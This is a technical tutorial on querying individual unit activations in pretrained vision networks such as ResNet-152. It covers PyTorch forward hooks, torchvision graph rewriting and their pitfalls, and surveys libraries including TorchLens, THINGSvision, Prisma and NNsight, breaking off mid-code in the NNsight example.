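# Querying individual neuron activations in pretrained vision networks

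## What it means to query a neuron

A vision network is a program that turns an image into numbers, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It works in layers. The first layer computes a block of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes another block from the one before it, until the last layer outputs the scores. Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A pretrained network has finished training, and anyone who has its weights can run it on their own images. Most users look only at the final scores, but software can also read any of the numbers computed in between. To query a neuron is to read what one small part of one layer outputs for an image, usually to learn what that part responds to. The network being examined is called the target network, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

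### Units, activations and maps

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a case with three inputs: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 arrives at

$$(0.34 \times 0.2) + (-0.02 \times 0.4) + (1.01 \times 0.6) = 0.666.$$

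A function called ReLU then sets any negative sum to zero and leaves other sums unchanged, so this neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation.

A convolutional layer slides a set of weights across the previous layer's output and does this kind of arithmetic at each position, which gives a grid of numbers. Each set of weights defines a channel, and the grid is that channel's activation map. A unit (or neuron) of a convolutional layer is one whole channel.

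*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, most of them in four successive stages. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first stage outputs 256 maps of 56 by 56 values. Each later stage outputs more maps of a smaller size, and the last outputs 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, or 100,352 numbers in all. PyTorch's widely used version, *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, names the four stages `layer1` to `layer4`, so "layer 4" means the output of the last stage, not the fourth of the 152 layers.

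Unit 122 in layer 4 is therefore one of 2,048 channels, and its map for one image holds 49 numbers. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) uses this address as an example of how to specify a unit for an experiment. The address is a position in an array (the 123rd channel if the software counts from zero, as Python does) and does not indicate what the unit detects. Each value corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the image but depends on a much wider area. Because the layer ends with a ReLU, no value is negative, and a zero means the unit did not respond at that location.

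Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position within a map, so unit 122 would count as 49 neurons with shared weights. Vision transformers, the other common family of networks, cut the image into patches and output a list of numbers for each patch, or token. A unit in these networks is one coordinate of that list and has one activation per token.

### The query as a function

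An activation query takes a model $M$, a layer $\ell$, a unit $u$ and an image $x$. It returns a map and a number:

$$A = h_{M,\ell}(x)_u, \qquad a = p(A),$$

where $h_{M,\ell}(x)$ is everything the layer outputs for the image, the subscript $u$ picks out one channel, and $p$ reduces the map to a single pooled activation, usually its mean or its maximum. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, take the mean over positions. For unit 122 that is

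$$a = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} A_{ij}.$$

The code of MAIA, an automated agent that runs such experiments, handles queries in much the same way. A user specifies the unit, layer and model once, then passes in images. The code returns the activation values and copies of the images masked to show the regions that activated the unit most.

A query can easily leave one of its four arguments underspecified. The name "ResNet-152" is ambiguous because PyTorch offers two sets of weights for it, one with 78.3% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection and one, from a newer training recipe, with 82.3%. Training doesn't tie a channel number to a particular job, so unit 122 under one set of weights has no special relation to unit 122 under the other. The image argument means the image after resizing and cropping, and the newer weights come with their own resizing rule. Queries should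 also run in evaluation mode. ResNet rescales its values after every convolution, and in PyTorch's training mode the rescaling uses statistics from the whole batch, so a unit's response to one image would depend on the other images in the batch.

### Three kinds of query

The plainest query asks how strongly a unit responds to a given image. The function above answers it directly.

People more often want to find the images that activate a unit most than to measure its activation on a given image. Nobody can simply run the network backwards to find these images, so the usual method is to run every image in a probing dataset through the network, record the unit's activation each time, and sort the images by activation. The top images are the unit's exemplars. Rott Shaham and colleagues keep the top 15 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. An older approach, which Feucht and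 Bau trace to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, creates an image by optimisation. It starts from an arbitrary picture and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation, without changing the network's weights.

The remaining kind of query tests a guess with new images. If a unit's exemplars all show dogs on grass, they cannot establish whether the unit responds to the dog, the grass or the two together. Testing the unit on a picture of a dog on a carpet and one of an empty lawn can largely resolve this. Researchers can photograph, generate or edit images for this purpose.

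Computationally, an exemplar search repeats the plain query over a dataset, and a test runs it on a few images chosen for the purpose. The prompt for a labelling agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) lists calls for all three: one returns activations and maps for any images, one returns exemplars, and two generate and edit images. The three differ a good deal as evidence. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues point out in *DUNE* (2026) that the choice of probing dataset determines which concepts can be found. A unit that responds to something absent from the dataset will still have 15 top images, and they will suggest the wrong answer. Tests on new images can cover concepts missing from the dataset, but only those the tester thinks of.

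### Why a query needs no training

The network already computes all these values during the forward pass, its ordinary run from image to scores. In PyTorch's code for ResNet, each step of this pass stores its result under the same name, `x`. After the step for layer 4, `x` holds all 2,048 maps. The next step overwrites `x`, so querying the units only requires saving a copy of the maps before then. This takes no labels or weight changes, and a single forward pass yields the activations of all 2,048 units.

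In layer 4 the network even does the pooling. The step that follows averages each 7 by 7 map down to one number, and the last layer computes the score of class $c$ as

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{u} W_{c,u}\, a_u,$$

with $a_u$ the mean activation of unit $u$, and $W$ and $b$ the last layer's weights and offsets. So the mean activation of unit 122 is already an ingredient of every class score. Units in earlier layers have no such simple link to the output, but reading them works the same way.

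### What "without retraining" means

Rott Shaham and colleagues write that their interface "supports querying arbitrary vision systems without retraining", in contrast to labelling methods that train specialised models on task-specific datasets. Those older methods do not retrain the network under study. MILAN, the labelling method they cite there, trains a separate model on human annotations to write the descriptions and leaves the target network unchanged (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022).

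The contrast is also slightly uneven, because a query returns numbers and a labelling method returns words. Either a person looking at exemplars or a describer has to turn the numbers into words. A describer is a model or procedure that turns evidence about a unit into a verbal description, and the question of training applies to it.

| Case | Target network | What someone must train first | Result |
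|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Weights fixed | Nothing | Activations and maps |
| Describing with existing models | Weights fixed | Nothing new | A description in words |
| Describing with a trained describer | Weights fixed | A describer, on human annotations | A description in words |

"Nothing new" in the middle row means that nobody has to collect annotated units and fit a model to them. MAIA still relies on GPT-4V to plan experiments and look at the results, and on Stable Diffusion to generate test images, and both of those took an enormous amount of training. A trained describer doesn't need fresh training for every target either, since Rott Shaham and colleagues ran the finished MILAN model on units from three different networks. The risk, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* acknowledges, is that the captioning model may behave unexpectedly far outside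 its training domain.

### Why people ask about single units

The most practical reason to query a neuron is auditing. Rott Shaham and colleagues want to know when a classifier relies on sensitive features such as race or gender, and where it makes systematic errors. A classifier may also rely on spurious features, which coincide with the right answer in the training images but not elsewhere. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), the project page for the same work, describes a test with a classifier of four dog breeds whose training images nearly always paired each breed with one background, such as snow or jungle. The agent identified final-layer units that responded to a breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier built on those units alone performed much better when the researchers scrambled the pairings.

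Editing is another reason to query neurons. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which switching off a single unit that responds to snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off twenty "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels. A query can show that a unit responds to snow, but researchers had to switch the unit off to show that the network uses that response.

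Researchers also query neurons simply to learn how networks represent things. Zimmermann and colleagues computed an automatic interpretability score for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The score estimates how often someone who has seen a unit's strongest and weakest images could tell which of two new images excites it more, so guessing would give 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, the 42 highest-scoring units among those not yet tested on people averaged 0.99, and the 42 lowest averaged 0.63. Tests with human participants confirmed the difference, so good example images make some units easy to understand but leave others nearly opaque.

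### When one unit is the wrong thing to ask about

A common problem is that a unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things. Bağcı and colleagues give the example of a unit in the last layer of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer. The image regions that activate it most strongly include dogs, violins and oceans. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They call a neuron polysemantic only if inputs from two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour for both concepts.

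Exemplar searches and tests are both weaker when a unit responds to more than one kind of object. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, but more strongly to dogs, the top 15 images may all show dogs, with violins appearing only further down the list. A test with new dog pictures will then succeed, and "dog" will look like a confirmed label. But the test only supports the claim that dogs excite the unit, not that nothing else does.

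The opposite problem is a concept that no single unit carries. Barez and colleagues report that research has moved towards features, which are often directions in the space of all a layer's activations. For layer 4 of ResNet-152, a direction is a list of 2,048 coefficients $v_u$, and its strength for an image is

$$f(x) = \sum_{u} v_u\, a_u(x).$$

Querying unit 122 is the special case in which $v_{122} = 1$ and every other coefficient is zero. There is no general reason for a network's concepts to align with individual units. One widely held explanation for why they may not is that networks represent more concepts than a layer has units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes neuron-by-neuron methods for tacitly assuming that there are no more concepts than units.

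The 49 numbers for unit 122 are still exactly what the network computed, though any short phrase that claims to summarize them may be wrong. Reading a direction also requires unit activations, since $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of them. Finding good coefficients for that sum is harder and often requires training. The best-known tool for finding them, a sparse autoencoder, is an extra model trained on the target network's activations, and Bağcı and colleagues object that it reproduces those activations only approximately. Their method avoids the extra model by splitting a unit's incoming weights among several subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original activation.

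## Reading a layer with PyTorch hooks and graph rewriting

To query unit 122, software has to copy the output of layer 4 before PyTorch's ResNet code overwrites it. One way is to edit that code, as Bhaskhar (2020) shows in *Intermediate Activations*. Bhaskhar calls this method tedious and messy because the user has to understand someone else's model and then maintain a second copy of it. Another way is to remove the model's last few layers and chain the rest into a new model, but this method can't read outputs inside a block.

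PyTorch has two built-in methods that avoid these problems. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls after a chosen part of the model runs. Graph rewriting produces a new model that returns a chosen layer's output.

### Forward hooks

A PyTorch model consists of modules, which are objects that hold weights and have a `forward` method for the computation. Modules can contain other modules. In ResNet-152, `layer4` is a module containing three blocks, and each block contains convolutions and other small modules. This code reads unit 122 with a hook:

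```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import resnet152, ResNet152_Weights

weights = ResNet152_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V2
model = resnet152(weights=weights).eval()
image = Image.open("dog.jpg").convert("RGB")
batch = weights.transforms()(image).unsqueeze(0)

stored = {}

def save(module, args, output):
    stored["layer4"] = output.detach().clone()

handle = model.get_submodule("layer4").register_forward_hook(save)
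with torch.no_grad():
    model(batch)
handle.remove()

unit_map = stored["layer4"][0, 122]   # 7 by 7 values
```

The first few lines load the model in evaluation mode and prepare the image the way these weights require. After that, the query has five steps:

1. Find the module by name. `print(model)` lists the names. Blocks within a layer have numbers that start from zero, so `layer4.2.bn3` is a module in the third block of layer 4.
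2. Register the function on that module. PyTorch returns a handle for removing it later.
3. Run the model on the image. The class scores don't matter here, so the code discards them.
4. Store the output. PyTorch calls `save` as soon as layer 4 finishes, and `save` puts a copy in a dictionary. The copy has 2,048 maps for each image in the batch, and `[0, 122]` picks the first image and channel 122.
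5. Remove the hook. Otherwise it stays on the model, and running the same notebook cell again adds a second one.

Hooks work because PyTorch code normally calls the module itself, as in `model(batch)`, rather than its `forward` method. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, such a call first runs any pre-hooks, which can change the input, then `forward`, and then the forward hooks. Calling `model.layer4.forward(x)` instead skips the hooks on `layer4` without raising an error.

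The hook receives the module, its inputs and its output. The inputs come as a tuple that holds only positional arguments, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the manual page for a variant that puts one hook on every module at once. If the hook returns nothing, the model carries on as usual. If it returns a value, that value replaces the module's output and the rest of the network uses it. This makes it easy to switch off a unit, as in the experiment with the "snow" unit and ski resorts:

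```python
def switch_off(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, 122] = 0
    return output
```

With this hook on `layer4`, the class scores are those the network would compute if unit 122 never responded. A hook meant only for reading should not return anything, because a stray return value replaces the layer's output and can change every later layer.

For large datasets, it is better to select the unit inside the hook. The full output of layer 4 takes about 400 kilobytes per image at the usual 32-bit precision, or 20 gigabytes for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Storing only `output[:, 122].detach().clone()` reduces the total to about 10 megabytes. Without `clone()`, the slice would keep all 2,048 maps in memory.

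### Graph rewriting

The other method uses `create_feature_extractor` from torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models. The function turns the model into a graph, in which each node is one operation, then builds a new model from part of that graph. PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* describes this process in four steps.

The function first traces the model symbolically. It runs the model's code with a proxy, a stand-in object without pixel values, in place of a real image. Whenever the code applies an operation to a proxy, the tracer records the operation as a node and returns another proxy. The nodes include module calls and PyTorch function calls, such as additions, that hooks cannot capture.

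The function then makes the nodes that the user chose into the outputs of the graph. Next it deletes whatever those outputs don't need, which includes everything downstream of them. Finally, it generates Python code from the remaining graph and packages it as a new module. For the running example:

```python
from torchvision.models.feature_extraction import (
    create_feature_extractor, get_graph_node_names)

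train_nodes, eval_nodes = get_graph_node_names(model)
print(eval_nodes[-6:])

extractor = create_feature_extractor(model, {"layer4.2.relu_2": "maps"})
with torch.no_grad():
    unit_map = extractor(batch)["maps"][0, 122]
```

The dictionary passed to `create_feature_extractor` pairs each node with a name for its output. The resulting extractor returns the same 49 numbers as the hook, and there is no hook to remove afterwards.

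Deleting the unused nodes can save a lot of time. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, and an extractor for layer 1 runs only the first three, whereas with a hook on layer 1 the whole network still runs unless the user stops it early. For layer 4 the saving is negligible, because only the averaging step and the last layer come after it. The extractor no longer returns class scores, but a user can get them by adding `"fc": "scores"` to the dictionary, where `fc` is the name of the last layer.

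Some models run different operations in training and evaluation, so PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.feature_extraction* traces the model once in each mode and keeps both graphs. Calling `train()` or `eval()` on the resulting feature extractor switches between them. If the two graphs have different lists of nodes, the code warns the user, who may then have to choose nodes for each mode separately.

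### Node names

A node's name is its path through the model, with dots between the parts. If a block uses the same module or operation more than once, torchvision adds a number to the later names. Each block in ResNet-152 calls its ReLU three times, so the nodes are `relu`, `relu_1` and `relu_2`. The count restarts in every block, so `layer4.2.relu_2` is the third ReLU call in the third block of layer 4, which is the last operation in that layer.

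The shorter name `layer4` also works, because `create_feature_extractor` interprets it as the last node in `layer4` to run. The PyTorch documentation advises care with such shortcuts, especially for layers with several outputs, since the last operation may not produce the output the user wants, although it does in ResNet. If a name doesn't exist in the model, the function raises an error with a message that reports the problem and suggests `get_graph_node_names`.

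A name copied from an example for another model can be more dangerous, because it may exist but refer to a different point in the network. The documentation uses `layer3.5.relu_2` for the end of layer 3 in ResNet-50, where that layer has six blocks. ResNet-152 has 36 blocks in layer 3, so the same name gives the output of the sixth block. No error appears, and the maps have the expected size and number of channels. The short name `layer3` is safer because it gives the end of the layer in both networks.

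### Hooks that store the wrong values

The repeated ReLU also causes trouble for hooks. PyTorch creates one ReLU module per block and calls it three times, so a hook on `layer4.2.relu` fires three times per image. If the hook saves its outputs under the same dictionary key, the last output overwrites the first two. A user who wanted the ReLU after the block's first convolution then gets the output of the whole block instead. The user can spot the mistake from the number of channels, which is 512 for the first two calls and 2,048 for the last. A hook that appends each output to a list keeps all three.

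With the hook above, `layer4.2.relu` ends up referring to the output of the third ReLU call. In `create_feature_extractor`, it refers to the output of the first, because the third has its own name. Both outputs have a channel 122, so either query returns a plausible map, and it is easy to miss that the maps come from different units.

In-place operations can also corrupt stored values. These write their result over their input to save memory, and ResNet uses two of them at the end of each block:

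```python
out = self.bn3(out)
...
out += identity
out = self.relu(out)
```

The first line rescales the values from the last convolution. The next adds the block's input, `identity`, and the last applies the ReLU. The addition and the ReLU both overwrite the memory that holds the output of `bn3`. If a hook on `bn3` stores `output` without copying it, the dictionary will hold the output of the whole block once the block has run. This error is detectable because the stored values contain no negative numbers, while `bn3` normally produces many.

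Saving a layer's output with `clone()` copies the values to new memory, so later operations can't overwrite them. `detach()` is not enough, because it removes the output from gradient tracking but still shares its memory. Bhaskhar's example uses `detach()` alone and works only because nothing later overwrites the three outputs she reads. `output.cpu()` is also unreliable, because it makes a copy when the model runs on a GPU but not when it runs on a CPU. A script that saves correct values on a GPU server can therefore save wrong ones on a laptop that runs the model on its CPU.

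Rewriting the graph doesn't fully solve this problem, because the new model can still contain in-place ReLU modules. For example, `layer4.2.bn1` comes just before the first ReLU in its block. If a user requests only that node, torchvision deletes the ReLU and the values are correct. If the user also requests `layer4`, the ReLU stays and overwrites the `bn1` values before the extractor returns them. Making a separate extractor for each node avoids this. So does setting `inplace = False` on every ReLU module before creating the extractor, which uses more memory but doesn't change the network's output.

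### Hooks that never fire

A hook can only read what goes into or comes out of a module. The addition `out += identity` is ordinary Python code inside a block's `forward` method, so there is no module to hook. This is a problem for anyone who wants the block's values before the final ReLU removes the negative ones. A forward hook on the ReLU receives its input, but only after the in-place ReLU has overwritten it.

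There are a few ways to get the sum:

- A pre-hook on `layer4.2.relu` can clone the input before the ReLU runs. It fires three times, and the third input is the sum.
- An extractor can return the node `layer4.2.add`, as long as the user doesn't request the ReLU after it as well.
- The user can edit the model. AImageLab's *Source code for backbone.ResNetBottleneck* has an option that saves a clone of the sum just before the last ReLU.

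Libraries such as TorchLens also record operations that are not modules.

Sometimes a model contains a module that it never calls. The standard example is in `nn.MultiheadAttention`, PyTorch's attention module, which mixes information between image patches in many vision transformers. Its `out_proj` module is the last step of the attention computation. A user in the forum thread *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook* put a hook on `out_proj` and found that the hook never ran. The reply explained that PyTorch passes the weights of `out_proj` to a function that does the whole computation, and never calls the module.

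PyTorch also has a faster version of this computation, which fuses several steps into one function. PyTorch uses it only under certain conditions, including evaluation mode and inputs that need no gradients, and activation queries often meet them. Switching the fast version off doesn't help, because the regular version also takes the weights directly from `out_proj`, as does the fast version's code, which *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention* reproduces.

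A hook on `out_proj` leaves its key missing from the dictionary because `out_proj` is never called. The attention module itself is called, and the first item it returns is what `out_proj` would have output, so a hook on that module can store `output[0].detach().clone()`. The mistake is easier to spot with `create_feature_extractor`, where requesting `out_proj` raises an error because the tracer treats attention as a single node.

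The user in that thread asked whether there was a systematic way to find modules that a model never calls. The reply knew of none except adding hooks and checking their output. That is easy to automate by counting calls:

```python
from collections import Counter

calls = Counter()
handles = [
    m.register_forward_hook(
        lambda mod, args, out, name=name: calls.update([name]))
    for name, m in model.named_modules()
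]
with torch.no_grad():
    model(batch)
for h in handles:
    h.remove()

print([n for n, _ in model.named_modules() if calls[n] != 1])
```

For ResNet-152, this prints the 50 block ReLUs, each with a count of three. For a vision transformer built on `nn.MultiheadAttention`, it also prints the output projections, with a count of zero. Running it once on an unfamiliar model finds reused modules and modules that never run. It cannot detect values that a later operation overwrites.

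### Models that cannot be traced

Symbolic tracing fails when a model's code branches on actual values. *符号追踪的局限性*, a Chinese edition of PyTorch's notes on the limits of tracing, gives the example `if x.sum() > 0`. During tracing, `x` is a proxy with no numeric sum to compare with zero, so tracing stops with the error "symbolically traced variables cannot be used as inputs to control flow".

Object detectors often run into this kind of problem. In *How to visualize detection pretrained models layer by layer?*, a forum user tried to make an extractor from Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, and got the error "Proxy object cannot be iterated". Torchvision's detectors loop over a list of input images, but a proxy has no length or items to loop over.

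Hooks are usually the easiest solution for such models, because the model's code runs normally on real images. However, a module's hook fires only if the current image leads the code to call that module. Someone who prefers an extractor can try tracing only the part of the detector that processes the image, which is often an ordinary classification network without its last layer. PyTorch also lets users mark a troublesome module as a leaf. The tracer then records it as one node without tracing its contents, so the user can't read anything inside it.

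Worse, tracing can succeed but produce the wrong model. *Use of random and fx symbolic tracing* describes a small network that draws a random number and applies a ReLU only if the number is below 0.5. The random number doesn't depend on the input, so it isn't a proxy, and the tracer evaluates the condition just once. It records the branch taken during tracing, and the new model takes that branch every time. A simple safeguard is to compare the extractor's output with a hook's output on a few images.

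### Compiled models

`torch.compile` speeds up a model by translating its Python code into optimised code. It originally ignored hooks, but forward hooks now work if the user registers them before compiling and does not change them afterwards (Constable, 2023, *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, last updated January 2026). By default, PyTorch does not check whether hooks have changed since compilation, because the checks take time.

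A hook added later may therefore never run. The error is obvious if the dictionary is empty, but if it still holds activations from an earlier run, the code will return the old image's values for the new image. Clearing the dictionary before every query prevents this. A hook removed later may also keep running. *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default*, the note that accompanied the original change to PyTorch, acknowledged "silent correctness issues" in these cases.

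The documentation is not entirely consistent. Constable's *PyTorch 2.0 nn.Module Support*, another copy of the page, states that PyTorch does detect added and removed hooks and recompiles the model. Registering hooks before compiling is safe in either case. Users who need to change hooks later can set `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False`, which turns the checks on but reduces speed somewhat.

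Hooks can also reduce the benefit of compiling. Constable warns that a hook on a common module, such as a convolution, forces PyTorch to run that module outside the compiled code, which may slow the model down considerably. For most queries it is simpler not to compile. `torch.compile(model)` returns a compiled version and leaves `model` usable as before, so a user can put hooks on the original and keep the compiled version for other work.

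### Choosing a method

In the deep learning library Keras, a user can read a layer without hooks by defining a second model with the same input and the intermediate layer as its output. For example, `keras.Model(model.inputs, model.get_layer("conv5_block3_out").output)` outputs the activations of the last block of Keras's ResNet-152. Keras normally puts the channel last, so the map for unit 122 is `[0, :, :, 122]` of that output. This is not the same unit 122 as in PyTorch, because the two libraries' pretrained weights differ.

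In PyTorch, the choice depends mostly on what the user wants to read:

| Task | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the output of a layer or block | Either | Number of channels and map size |
| Read an early layer for many images | `create_feature_extractor` | Node name is right for this model |
| Switch off or change a unit | Forward hook that returns the new output | The class scores change only while the hook is on |
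| Read a module that the model calls several times | Extractor with a numbered node, or a hook that appends to a list | Which call each output comes from |
| Read a value just before an in-place operation | Forward hook with `clone()` | Negative values are still there |
| Read an addition or other operation that is not a module | Extractor, or a pre-hook on the next module | No later in-place operation has changed the value |
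| Read the output projection of `nn.MultiheadAttention` | Forward hook on the whole attention module | The output is a tuple, and the first item is the one needed |
| Read a layer in an object detector | Forward hook | The hook fires for every image |
| Read a layer in a compiled model | Forward hook on the uncompiled original | The dictionary is empty before each run |

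## Libraries that expose every layer of a model

A hook like the one above is enough to read unit 122 from one layer of one network. It takes more work to read the sum inside every block, or to compare a layer across forty networks that all use different module names. Several free libraries automate most of that work.

These libraries differ mainly in whether they run the original model. TorchLens, THINGSvision and NNsight do, while Prisma copies the model's weights into its own version of the network, which gives every model the same layer names but can introduce errors.

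### TorchLens

PyTorch models are built from a limited set of elementary functions, such as convolution, addition and ReLU. *TorchLens* (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) records everything a model computes by logging each call to these functions. Just before the model runs, it replaces every PyTorch function that returns a tensor (PyTorch's array of numbers) with a wrapper, called a decorator, that does the same calculation and also logs the inputs and output. It tags each output so that the log can link the operation that produced it to later operations that use it. After the forward pass, it restores the original functions.

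The log has an ordinary entry for the addition `out += identity`, which no hook can access directly, and a separate entry for each of the three ReLU calls in a block. Models with loops and `if` statements also work, because their code runs normally on a real image.

```python
import torchlens as tl

log = tl.log_forward_pass(model, batch, layers_to_save=["layer4"])
unit_map = log["layer4"].activation[0, 122]
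```

The log accepts module names like `layer4` and names that follow the same pattern in every model. For example, `relu_3_6` is the third ReLU and the sixth operation overall. These patterned names are useful for operations outside any module, but inserting an operation early in a model renumbers everything after it.

"Every operation" means every PyTorch function that the model's Python code calls. If one function does several steps internally, as the fast version of attention does, TorchLens records only that function's inputs and outputs.

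#### The check on saved activations

A saved activation can have the right shape and the wrong values, as with the overwritten `bn3` output in the previous section. TorchLens has a check for this, which works backwards from the class scores:

1. Take the model's final output, which is available from an ordinary run.
2. Run the operation that produced it again, using the saved inputs. The result must match.
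3. Run it once more with random numbers as inputs. The result should now be different, except in special cases such as multiplication by zero.
4. Treat each of the saved inputs as the next output to check, and continue back to the image.

If the log held the whole block's output under `bn3`, repeating the addition would add `identity` a second time, and the result would not match the saved one. The check can't detect a wrong choice of layer or an incorrectly prepared image, since those mistakes still produce a consistent log.

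Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran the check on all of torchvision's image and video models and more than 700 models from timm, a large collection of pretrained vision networks. In a 2023 conference summary with the same title, they put the total at over 800, including audio and language models.

#### What it costs

The check requires all the intermediate tensors. For ResNet-152, these take up about 320 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision, roughly 800 times the size of layer 4's output. Saving them for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about 16 terabytes. It makes more sense to run the check on one image and save only the required layer for the rest.

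The *TorchLens* page on PyPI lists other ways to save memory. The library can write activations straight to disk, or apply a function to each one and keep only the result, such as a single channel. A lighter mode called fastlog records only the operations that match a rule and skips most information about the model's structure.

TorchLens does not work on models compiled with `torch.compile`, because compiled operations do not go through its replacement functions. According to PyPI, it raises an error or warning for these models. Sharing saved logs is also a security risk because they contain a Python pickle file, which can run arbitrary code when someone loads it.

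TorchLens has supported changing activations since version 2.0, though this was only an idea for future work in the 2023 preprint. The user copies a log, changes an operation's output and then computes the effect with `replay` or `rerun`. `replay` recomputes the later operations from the log, which is suitable when the edit doesn't change which operations run. `rerun` runs the whole model again.

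#### How it compares with other methods

Taylor and Kriegeskorte compare TorchLens with five alternatives. One of them, Surgeon-PyTorch, is a small package that can also split off part of a model for separate training.

| Method | Ease of use | Models covered | Values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLens | Easy | All | All |
| Editing the model's code | Hard | All | All |
| Forward hooks | Medium | Effectively all | Module outputs |
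| THINGSvision | Easy | A fixed collection | Module outputs |
| torchvision's feature extraction | Medium | Those whose operations don't vary between runs | All |
| Surgeon-PyTorch | Easy | Those whose operations don't vary between runs | All |

TorchLens's developers made this table, and it omits speed and memory use, on which a plain hook would do better. The entry "All" also overstates torchvision's coverage, because torchvision treats PyTorch's attention module as a single node. The table is still a good guide to which methods can read the output of an addition and which can handle a model that branches.

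### THINGSvision

THINGSvision came out in 2021 for cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, who often compare a network's activations with brain recordings or human judgements. Many of them have little programming experience, so the library automates the extraction. The user chooses a network, a module and a batch size, and THINGSvision loads the network, prepares a folder of images and saves the module's output for each image to a file. It can also load a network with random weights, which helps show whether a result depends on training or only on the architecture.

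The 2021 version covered torchvision's models, the image-and-text model CLIP, and CORnet, a family of networks modelled on the primate visual system. New torchvision models become available automatically, but the developers have to add support for other new models.

THINGSvision saves a list of image file names in the order it processed them, and users can supply their own order. Operating systems sort file names differently, so the rows of an activation file may not follow the order the user expects. If they don't, the user will match activations to the wrong images, and an exemplar search will return the wrong pictures without raising an error.

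 Most analyses in computational neuroscience need one long row of numbers per image, so THINGSvision can flatten the maps. For layer 4, the map of channel $k$ then starts at column $49k$. Unit 122 therefore occupies columns 5,978 to 6,026, counting from zero:

```python
unit_maps = features[:, 5978:6027].reshape(-1, 7, 7)
```

The 2021 interface has only a yes-or-no setting for pretrained weights, so a user should check which of the two ResNet-152 sets it loads before comparing its unit 122 with unit 122 in someone else's model.

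### Prisma

Prisma (2025) is a library for vision and video transformers. It supports more than 75 models from timm, OpenCLIP and Hugging Face. It can't load ResNet-152, which is a convolutional network.

The same component has a different name in each source. For example, each transformer block contains a small two-layer network called the MLP. In the tenth block, the MLP's first weights are named `blocks.9.mlp.fc1.weight` in timm and `visual.transformer.resblocks.9.mlp.c_fc.weight` in OpenCLIP. Prisma has its own transformer code, HookedViT, which always names these weights `blocks.9.mlp.W_in`. To load a model, Prisma builds a HookedViT of the right size and copies each original weight to its new name, rearranging the weights where necessary.

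HookedViT also contains named hook points, which are modules that pass their input on unchanged. They sit at places where ordinary code has no module to hook. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a 2024 post by Prisma's developers, explains that they adapted the design from TransformerLens, a library for language models, to avoid working with PyTorch's normal hooks. One call runs the model and collects the values in a cache:

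```python
output, cache = vit.run_with_cache(batch)
neuron = cache["blocks.9.mlp.hook_post"][0, :, 122]
```

Here `vit` is a model that Prisma has already loaded. The result has one value per token for neuron 122 in the tenth block's MLP. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 197 values, one for each of the 196 patches and one for an extra token that summarises the image.

Shared layer names are most useful for comparing models. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) studies how transformers respond to striped patterns at different angles, and describes Prisma, TransformerLens and NNsight as standard infrastructure. Its models have between 12 and 48 blocks, so it compares blocks at the same relative depth. A quarter of the way through is block 3 in a 12-block model and block 12 in a 48-block model. If each model names its layers differently, a script for this comparison needs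 a separate set of layer names for each one.

#### What can go wrong in the conversion

The worst conversion errors leave every shape correct, so the program keeps running. PyTorch's linear layers store their weights with outputs first, while HookedViT's `W_in` puts inputs first. If the conversion code doesn't transpose a rectangular matrix, PyTorch reports a shape mismatch, but a square matrix loads without an error and the layer computes the wrong outputs.

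OpenAI's original CLIP models use QuickGELU, an approximation of the activation function GELU. The two functions never differ by more than about 0.02 for the same input, so a copy that uses GELU by mistake still gives reasonable class scores, which makes the mistake hard to spot. But the copy's activations are slightly wrong in every block, and the errors can build up.

A conversion can also change a unit on purpose. TransformerLens can simplify a model's weights as it loads them, and one option subtracts the average from the values that pass between blocks. If $x$ is the list of $d$ values for one token, coordinate 122 becomes

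$$x'_{122} = x_{122} - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i.$$

This doesn't affect the class scores in a suitable transformer, because each block subtracts the same average before using the values. But coordinate 122 will have a different value, and may have different exemplars, so matching class scores don't show that a unit is the same. A better test is to put a hook on the original model and compare the activations on a few images.

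### NNsight

NNsight wraps an existing PyTorch model and keeps its code and weights. The user writes reads and edits inside a tracing block, and NNsight carries them out as the model runs:

```python
from nnsight import NNsight

wrapped = NNsight(model)
with wrapped.trace(batch):
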